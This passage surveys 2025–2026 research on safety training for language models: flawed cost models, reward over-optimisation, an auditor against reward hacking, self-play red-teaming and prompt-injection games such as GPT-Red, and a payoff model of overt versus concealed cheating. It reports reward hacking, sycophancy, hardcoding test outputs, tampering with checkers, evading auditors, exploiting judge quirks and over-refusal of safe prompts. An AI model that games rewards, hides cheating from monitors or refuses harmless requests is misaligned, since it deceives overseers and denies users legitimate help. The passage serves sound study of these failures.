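*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Safe RLHF cost model with human experts on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The experts judged at least 714 safe. The cost model labelled only 94 safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of those, so it recognised at most 12% of the safe answers. When one reply advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, the cost model rated it unsafe, apparently because the text mentioned picking locks.

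Dai and colleagues had measured 84% to 96% accuracy on their own test data. The cost model may do much worse on unfamiliar prompts, or the two teams may have applied it differently. False alarms like these push the learner to refuse harmless requests, and no multiplier would penalise the eight harmful answers among the 94.

Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking term, which forces one of two harmless answers to have a higher cost. They argue that this term outweighs the safety labels because k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. In Dai and colleagues' formula, however, every comparison also includes two label terms, so the ratio of ranking terms to label terms stays the same as k grows. The ranking term can still raise a safe answer's cost, but the number of comparisons isn't evidence that more answers make this worse.

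Their replacement combines a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe with a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost exceeds the limit. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness 59% of the time, counting ties as half. They also report that Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 98 of 120 jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards), while their model gave unsafe answers to 14. They used their own cost model to label these answers, so the human comparison is stronger evidence.

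### Optimising against a fixed judge

A cost or reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail during training, because the learner shifts towards whatever it overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model uses them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, correctly ranking the two common answers but overrating the rare one. The formula for π_λ, with no cost term, then gives these results as the drift penalty weakens:

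| Drift penalty β | Share of the overrated answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

True quality rises while the learner shifts from the second answer to the first, then falls as it shifts to the third, but the learned reward rises throughout. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern systematically in 2022 and called it over-optimisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their "ground truth" was itself a fixed reward model standing in for human raters.

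Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a language model as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions, but its grades played no part in the reward. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the stronger judge's score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak. A judge that was always too strict or too lenient by the same amount could not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

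As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that the learner can't rely on any one of them. In game terms, the auditor plays a mixed strategy. Leaving out about half raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed over-optimisation but didn't stop it.

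True performance doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and between steps 15 and 45 the learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the reference model was only about 0.007 by step 45, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward is still reliable. Over the full run, accuracy on a set of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points, while the answers grew longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

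Not every error causes over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks answers correctly, so maximising its score does no damage. The same kind of error matters in a cost model, because the auditor compares its scores with a limit. If the model underestimates every cost by 1, the learner's true cost can exceed the limit by 1.

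In these experiments, the learner tries to raise a reward indefinitely. The pressure to lower a cost eases once the average cost reaches the limit, so over-optimisation of costs may be milder. But the learner still gains by finding answers whose cost the scoring model underestimates, as with Model C in the first section. Collecting new ratings and retraining the scoring model helps, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

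### Training an auditor against a model that cheats

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for a reward model's errors before the learner can exploit them. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards from a fixed reward model while evading an Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

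reward + 0.5 · ln A − 0.1 · KL(Hacker ‖ starting model).

The Auditor trains on human-preferred answers, as examples of genuine quality, and on suspicious answers from the Hacker. An answer is suspicious if it earns more reward than the preferred answer and if, in activation space, the direction from the rejected answer to it differs from the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The Auditor also trains on up to 1,000 past Hacker answers it failed to catch, so that it doesn't forget old tricks, much as in the fictitious play of the subgroup game.

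In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed while a new learner trains on reward × A^γ, where γ sets how strongly a low A reduces the reward. A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits in a test where both had similarly high rewards. With γ = 2 and these averages, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit. The rule needs positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it.

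The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and cheating on code includes hardcoding the expected outputs of visible tests.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
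| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped, but the Auditor helped more and preserved nearly all the gain in helpfulness. These measures come from separate tests and an outside judge, so they reflect more than how well the learner satisfies the Auditor. The learner still cheated on code almost five times as often as before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues also used the γ and Auditor size that worked best for each task, so the results probably look somewhat better than they would on a new task.

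The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Beigi and colleagues report that it ranks a genuine answer above an exploit 79% to 84% of the time, but elsewhere they give error rates of 4% to 9%. These figures can't both describe the same set of answers, so the lower error rates presumably come from an easier set.

The method requires access to the reward model's activations, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures that stem from the human preference data. The learner is also training against a fixed auditor again. They argue this is safe because the Hacker has already tried much harder to evade detection than an ordinary learner would. That argument covers only the kinds of exploit the Hacker found. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length itself. But it reduced cheating on code only from 61.3%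 to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

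## Attacker models that search for failures during training

The Hacker in Beigi and colleagues' method looked for errors in a reward model. A more direct approach is to train a language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make the learner itself misbehave. The learner, called the defender, then trains on those prompts under the constraint that it should not give a harmful answer to any prompt. Adversarial training for image classifiers uses the same idea, but text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel, so the attacker has to learn which prompts work.

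The method grew out of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can fix the weaknesses they find. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues described a large effort of this kind, and Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another. Developers would collect the successful attacks, retrain the model and start again. Training the attacker and the target model together shortens this cycle to a single training step.

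### One round of the game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both roles under different instructions. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the prompt asks for.
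2. The defender answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A judge, here a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the rewards from both roles.

The defender gains h points for a safe answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for the reverse. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

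| Prompt, according to the judge | Answer | Defender's score | Score if h = 2 and f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | 3 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | h − f | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − f | −3 |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | h + f | 3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | 1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | f − h | −1 |

The harmless seeds give the defender a reason not to refuse everything. With an even mix of prompts and the values in the last column, refusing everything earns 2 points on average and ideal behaviour earns 3. The last row matters when an attacker disguises a request so well that the judge takes it for harmless. If h and f were equal, a harmful answer to that prompt would score 0, the same as a refusal, so h must be larger than f for every safe answer to beat every harmful one.

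Attackers can also exploit the reward by dropping the harmful aim, since defenders answer harmless rewrites more readily. Liu and colleagues add a reward for keeping the aim. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies a score for how fully the defender answers by a score for how well the answer fulfils the original aim. Suppose one rewrite loses the aim and scores 1 and 0.1, while another scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying ranks the second rewrite higher, by 0.25 to 0.10, whereas adding would rank the first higher, by 1.1 to 1.0.

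The two players also need to be fairly evenly matched, because common training algorithms learn from differences between several attempts at the same prompt. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. The starting defender in CHASE refused nearly every plain harmful request and complied with nearly every disguised one. Its attempts at the same prompt therefore rarely differed in score, and reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on disguised requests only from 0% to 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many answers from this partly trained defender and fine-tuned it on its own best refusals.

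### A theorem about safe answers at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an exact Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. The proof uses simpler scores than the table above, with −1 for a harmful answer, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a bare refusal.

At an equilibrium, no prompt draws a harmful answer from the defender. If some prompt x did, the attacker could send x every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by switching at an equilibrium, its current strategy must already hold the score to −1. But the defender could then gain a full point by refusing everything, which scores 0 against any attacker, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

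The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the defender must always be able to refuse and score zero, so that it has a safe strategy to fall back on. Second, the judge must score answers correctly. If it gives some harmful answers a score of zero or more, the defender can evade it by continuing to produce those answers at equilibrium.

The proof also treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose the defender answers some prompt harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1, and gives an excellent safe answer the other 60%, scoring 1. Its average score on that prompt is 0.2. If the attacker can already hold the score to 0 with other prompts, it has no reason to send this one, and the defender then gains nothing by improving its answer.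 The game can therefore stay at equilibrium while the defender still answers this prompt harmfully 40% of the time.

The training rewards include extra terms, for example for correct formatting, so the real game isn't exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as limits on which strategies the players may use, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of these limits forbids refusing harmless prompts, and the proof depends on a strategy of refusing everything. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts could replace that strategy in the proof, but it would have to recognise every disguised request, which is the skill that training is meant to produce.

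Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. The hardness results for games between two networks give no general reason to expect that training will.

### Fixed prompts, frozen opponents and adaptive attackers

Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker that adapts during training helps in practice by comparing self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions of their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also trained on ordinary helpful answers to preserve its conversational quality. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates on adversarial prompts.

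| Test | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN (jailbreaks collected online) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o in conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack tests. The gap was widest on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests were also the seeds for training, and there was no gap on DAN. Self-play without the helpful answers cut attack success on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the win rate in conversation fell to 21.0%.

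The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the attacker adapting. The defender trained on fixed prompts seems to have seen only plain requests, while the other defender also saw rewritten ones, so some of the gain may have come from training on disguised prompts, whether or not the attacker adapted.

Freezing the defender has a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 listed tactics. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Game theory would predict this collapse. Some single move is always a best response to an opponent that never changes, so mixing tactics helps the attacker only when the defender can react.

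The self-play defenders were also more resistant to attack methods not used in training, with other judges scoring the results. Success rates for PAIR, which refines a prompt over repeated attempts, fell by 39% to 51%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were much harder to stop. They still succeeded on 62%, 80% and 66% of harmful requests for the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, down from 88%, 88% and 76%. The test used only 50 requests, so the middle model resisted just four more than before. The attacker in training rewrites a single prompt, so the defender was never trained against requests that unfold over several turns.

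### Should the game be zero-sum?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's reward should not simply be the defender's with the sign changed. With that reward, the attacker wins whenever the defender produces gibberish, because gibberish neither helps the user nor properly declines a harmful request. Confusing a model this way is easier than getting harmful help from it, and a defender that trains against such attacks learns little about real misuse.

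In a game called AdvGame, the attacker gets a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Gibberish prompts cause neither mistake, so the attacker gets no reward for them.

Paulus and colleagues also give the attacker and defender separate weights. They argue that a model that can be instructed to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Training did make Liu and colleagues' shared model safer in the defender's role, but anyone who can run it with their own instructions could ask it to play the attacker.

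As in the previous section, a drift penalty gives each player a unique best response, so AdvGame has a unique equilibrium if the players can choose any distribution over texts. The defender's ideal answer to a prompt then doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so in theory the attacker only chooses which prompts the defender trains on. Harmful answers become rare at this equilibrium but remain possible. With Paulus and colleagues' drift penalty of 0.1, if the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one 73% of the time, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of about 22,000.

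AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in that its judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, and that its players generate their training texts from a running average of their recent weights. The table shows attack success rates for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
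| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, with direct scores and ordinary reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The third row is closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its changed rewards and separate weights. Those two changes brought a large improvement on WildJailbreak and small ones elsewhere. No experiment tests the two changes separately, and the training judges also differed, so the evidence that the game should not be zero-sum is weaker than it appears from the overall results. The comparing judge and the averaged weights made more difference.

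The fifth row is a better test of adaptation than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because here both defenders saw rewritten prompts. When the attacker was trained to succeed, the final attack success rate fell by roughly half on WildJailbreak and hardly changed on HarmBench.

With the judge that scored answers separately, both players earned higher rewards on validation prompts, but the defender did worse on every benchmark. Although rewards from different judges aren't strictly comparable, the result fits the pattern seen when models are over-optimised against a judge.

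AdvGame's gains were smaller in some settings. On a Llama model, attack success on DAN was still 42.0% after AdvGame training, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. The AdvGame-trained model also answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 98.8%. On the Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, but an attack that uses gradients to find unreadable strings still worked 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. The drift penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker writing readable text, so the defender never trains against such strings.

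### GPT-Red and many defenders at once

In July 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues), which describes a far larger game that the company ran against prompt injections. These are instructions hidden in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads during a task, and they aim to make the agent act against its user. Training the attacker, also called GPT-Red, took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest published safety training run at the time.

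In each round, the attacker may edit a single tool result or a few unprivileged files that the defender will read. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks give it a reward of zero if it edits something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it does poorly if it ignores everything it reads.

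With one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues had more success training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine frozen defenders, the attacker learned to probe each defender and tailor its attack, and attacks that beat one defender often failed against the others. With such a population, no single attack works on every defender, so an attacker that keeps repeating one gets less reward.

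OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model that July. The game itself used models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders, so even a theorem about its equilibrium would not cover GPT-5.6. The tests gave a range of results:

- In an exercise modelled on a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- On attacks, datasets and a whole domain that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
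- None of the human-written attacks from the competition succeeded, once the researchers had corrected one grading error.

The first figure is the least independent, because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. OpenAI made the held-out sets hard on purpose by training on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and testing on the stronger half. Some of these sets also contain label errors that make a perfect score impossible. The human attacks come from an outside source, but the attackers wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The exercise left out the system-level protections around a deployed model, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

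The attackers found errors in the judge as well as in the defenders. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check then marked an innocuous answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. The attacker earns a reward for a failure that never happened, and the defender learns to accommodate the check's quirks.

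### Old attackers against new defenders

When an attacker and a defender train together, the attack success rate is hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. To tell the difference, researchers save versions of both during training and test each attacker against each defender, a procedure called cross-play. The defender has made lasting progress if its later versions resist both old and new attackers. A later version that fails against attacks an earlier one had learned to stop has forgotten that defense.

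In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting by replaying attacks that once worked and recording how much their success rate has risen. They also give an example of a misleading success rate. Their own method and MAGIC, an earlier game of this type, both ended with attackers that rarely beat their own defenders. They then tested the attackers on four models that neither attacker had trained against.

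| Attacker | Success against its own defender | Average success against four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 7.7% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 5.3% | 67.7% |

Between steps 150 and 300, the MAGIC attacker's success against its own defender halved. This does not show that the defender improved, because the attacker had become worse than an untrained one against all four other models. DACE's attacker kept improving, although its success against its own defender was about equally low.

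To keep attacks varied, DACE sorts them into a grid of 12 types of harm and 10 styles, and rewards the attacker for using neglected cells. Late in training, its attacks covered 88% of the 120 cells, while MAGIC's covered 46%. But DACE's attacks were hardly more evenly spread. Their entropy was equivalent to an equal spread over 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC, so most of the extra cells DACE covered must have received few attacks.

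To prevent forgetting, DACE also keeps a pool of attacks that have succeeded and mixes some of them into the defender's training. For each attack it tracks s successes and f failures and estimates the chance of another success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). It multiplies both counts by 0.9 in every round so that older results count less. A new attack starts at 2/3. If it fails in the next round, its estimate falls to 0.49, but DACE keeps it because a single refusal may have been luck. A second failure in the following round lowers the estimate to 0.38, and DACE drops the attack because the estimate is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2.

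In cross-play, attackers from earlier rounds succeeded at most 1.88% of the time against later DACE defenders, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for attackers facing defenders from the same round. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, and later defenders lowered every attacker's success rate, so both players improved.

That progress was partly specific to the attacker the defender trained against. The untrained attacker beat the DACE defender 10.3% of the time, about twice as often as the fully trained DACE attacker did. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of a strong defender, but it also suggests that the defender had adapted to the trained attacker's style and was less prepared for cruder rewrites. Attacks over several turns still succeeded on 79.1% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%. DACE's grid and pool describe only single prompts, so they don't cover these attacks.

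### When later rounds stop helping

Progress can also stall. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail, a separate language model that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. The attacker can read the guardrail's explanations and adjust. Training revises written guidelines rather than model weights. After each round, a language model rewrites the guidelines that the guardrail and the attacker follow, based on what worked and what failed.

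Man and colleagues updated each player four times and then ran every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 training scenarios. The average attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second, but the third and fourth updates brought no further improvement. Each new attacker did better than the last against the current guardrail by only 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and a single scenario accounts for about 1.5 points. Here too the last iterate wasn't the best choice, and Man and colleagues deployed the guardrail from the second update.

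No attacker was the strongest against every guardrail. The third was the most successful against the first three guardrails, while the second and fourth each did best against one of the later ones. This means a guardrail trained only against the latest attacker can return to earlier weaknesses. Suppose attacker P beats guardrail X 60% of the time and guardrail Y 20%, and attacker Q does the reverse. Training against P leads to Y, and training against Q leads back to X. An equal mixture of P and Q succeeds 40% of the time against either guardrail, so lowering that rate requires a better guardrail than X or Y.

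FORK therefore calculates such mixtures from a table of past results and draws its training opponents from them. In a separate test, 31.1% of attacks succeeded after this training, compared with 36.2% when the players always trained against the latest opponent and 35.8% when the attacker never changed. Training against only the latest opponent therefore did no better than training against a static one. Each figure comes from a single training run, and differences of this size could be partly chance.

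Wallace and colleagues saw steadier gains at a larger scale. On a task about conflicting instructions, later versions of their attacker almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. When they trained an attacker alone, it did well against its own target but worse against other models. The difference from FORK may be due to the amount of training, since four rewrites of a guideline document train an attacker far less than a long reinforcement learning run does.

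CHASE tests whether attacks discovered by a model prepare a defender better than a known family of attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained two defenders in the same way, one on their attacker's rewrites and the other on attacks from PAIR. They tested both on five attack methods, using a score that reflects both whether the defender complied and how specific and convincing its harmful answer was. The average score fell by 43.2% for the defender trained on discovered attacks and by 28.6% for the one trained on PAIR, which did well mainly against PAIR. After three cycles of attack and defence, the reduction reached 76.0%, though each cycle gained less than the one before. This shows continued progress against outside attacks, but it doesn't test whether the third defender still resists the first attacker, as a cross-play test would.

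The CHASE attacker often succeeded with prompts set in fiction, and the defender learned to refuse many prompts of this kind, including safe ones. After one cycle, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it complied with only 44% of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and with just 8% of those set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

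## What decides between compliance and evasion

Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that whether a learner obeys the constraint or evades the auditor depends on how much reward each behaviour earns. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats training as a form of selection, in which behaviours that earn more reward than average become more common. The constraint in his model is a ban on cheating, which means collecting the reward for a task without doing it.

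### What each action pays

The learner faces a series of tasks, some of which have no legitimate solution. A coding task, for instance, may come with a faulty test that no correct program can pass. On each task the learner takes one of four actions:

- Honest work earns a reward of 1, minus a cost of effort e, if the task is solvable. If it isn't, the learner gives up and earns nothing.
- Overt cheating costs k and earns the full reward unless a penalty takes it away.
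- Concealed cheating costs a further c, and the auditor detects it less often.
- Reporting that the task is impossible earns nothing unless developers pay for it.

The auditor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d_K. "Concealed" refers only to the lower detection rate, not to intent.

Without a penalty, overt cheating pays c more than concealed cheating, so the learner has no reason to conceal anything. Suppose developers now withhold the reward whenever the auditor detects cheating. Overt cheating then pays 1 − d_O − k, and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k. Concealed cheating pays more if

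d_O − d_K > c.

The left side is how much concealment lowers the chance of losing the reward, and the right side is what concealment costs. When this condition holds, the penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only if concealed cheating pays less than giving up, which pays 0. That requires

d_K > 1 − c − k.

For example, let d_O = 0.9, d_K = 0.3, c = 0.1 and k = 0.05. The table shows the learner's payoff from each action on a task it knows is unsolvable, before any change and under three possible responses by the developers.

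| Action | No penalty | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus 0.80 for a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The penalty makes concealed cheating the learner's best choice. The auditor catches 30% of it and would have to catch more than 85% to make giving up a better choice.

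The penalty works better on tasks that the learner can probably solve. If w is the probability that a task is unsolvable, the expected reward for honest work is (1 − w)(1 − e). With e = 0.2, this exceeds 0.55 when w is below 31%. The penalty therefore restores honest work on tasks where the learner is fairly confident, and replaces overt cheating with concealed cheating on the rest.

These changes can look like success to the developers. Suppose 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the learner can tell which. Before the penalty, it cheats overtly on every task, and the auditor flags 90% of them. Afterwards, it cheats only on the unsolvable tasks, and the auditor flags 9% of all tasks. Flags have fallen by 90%, but cheating has fallen by only 70%.

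A larger penalty helps only if the auditor can tell concealed cheating from honest behaviour. Suppose each flag also brings a fine. If the auditor never flags honest behaviour, a fine of more than 1.83 times the reward makes concealed cheating worse than giving up. If it flags 10% of honest episodes, the fine must exceed 2.75 times the reward. If it flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

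### How long a penalty appears to work

Training can reinforce only what the learner already does at least occasionally, and concealed cheating may be rare when the penalty begins. In Hochberg's simulations with a small neural network, concealed cheating took over the unsolvable tasks after a median of 250 updates when it began as 1% of actions, 1,950 when it began as 0.3%, and 18,450 when it began as 0.1%. In the 0.1% case, 7 of 20 runs had still not switched to it by update 20,000. These runs used plain gradient steps, and a different optimiser shortened the delay considerably.

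A small initial tendency to cheat can also affect whether a language model learns to cheat during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or fake by tampering with the files that check the answer. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B was among the six that did not. But when Qwen2.5-7B was first fine-tuned on about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, the same reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to 96%. When the researchers removed the cheating samples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero.

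The same experiment shows that a penalty can work when concealment doesn't help the model. A simple comparison of files reveals any tampering, so d_O and d_K are both close to 1. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties that took away 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward for cheating. All three brought the cheating rate below 20%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. On a separate set of programming problems, the strongest penalty reduced cheating from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Even that penalty left a cheater with a quarter of the reward, which is more than an honest failure earned, so the payoff model predicts some remaining cheating.

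### Repairing the reward and paying for reports

Developers can also remove the reward for cheating, for example by making test files read-only and scoring programs on tests that the learner never sees. Both kinds of cheating then lower the learner's net reward whether or not the auditor detects them, so concealment brings no advantage. If the loss is small, however, training reduces cheating slowly. Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and if they rely on the auditor to find them, exploiting the flaws it misses will still be rewarded.

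When a complete repair isn't possible, developers can reward the learner for reporting that a task is impossible. The reward r must exceed what concealed cheating earns, here 0.55. To discourage false reports, the developers check a share σ of reports and give no reward for wrong ones. A report then earns r[1 − σ(1 − w)] on average, where w is the probability that the task is unsolvable. The table shows the learner's best choice for different values of w when r = 0.80.

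| Reports checked | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only if certainly solvable | Never | At any doubt |
| 20% | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |
| 45% | Below 31% | Never | Above 31% |
| 80% | Below 31% | 31% to 61% | Above 61% |
| 100% | Below 31% | 31% to 69% | Above 69% |

If too few reports are checked, the learner reports tasks that it could probably have solved, but too many checks make reporting risky on doubtful tasks, and the learner goes back to concealed cheating on those. A reward of 0.60 per report would require checking only 12% of reports, but it leaves little margin for error. If the auditor catches 10% of concealed cheating instead of 30%, concealed cheating earns 0.75 on average, and the learner will never choose a report worth 0.60. The developers can't work out the right reward from the auditor's flags, because the right reward depends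 on how much cheating the auditor misses.

The order of the changes matters too. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network that handled all tasks, concealed cheating still dominated the unsolvable tasks in 50 of 100 runs when the reward for reports began at the same time as the penalty. When the reward was in place first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. The order probably matters because false reports lose out on solvable tasks, and the network generalizes this to unsolvable tasks before reporting spreads there.

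Experiments with language models support the basic comparison of payoffs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a short program was correct. Answering "correct" earned b without any check. Answering "buggy" earned r if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. A model that finds such an input with probability p should stay honest about buggy programs when pr is greater than b. Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in routine bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training raised p soon enough.

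They also found that the reward for the honest answer can be too high. Before training, their two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. After 100 training steps at pr/b = 2, these figures were 79% and 78%. At pr/b = 3, they fell to 45% and 52%, because the models had begun to call correct programs buggy.

The mathematics test is closest to rewarding reports. The model scored 0 for saying "I don't know" and lost λ points for a wrong answer. It answered correctly 70% of the time, so it should start saying "I don't know" to every question once λ exceeds 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. The model kept answering in one run with λ at about 3, and collapsed into "I don't know" in two runs with λ at about 9.

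Bottman and Oblomkov likewise found that an early generous phase helps. On the harder logic puzzles, the honesty of a model trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to at most 47%. A model that was first rewarded only for verified answers stayed at least 67% honest when it later trained under the same payoffs.

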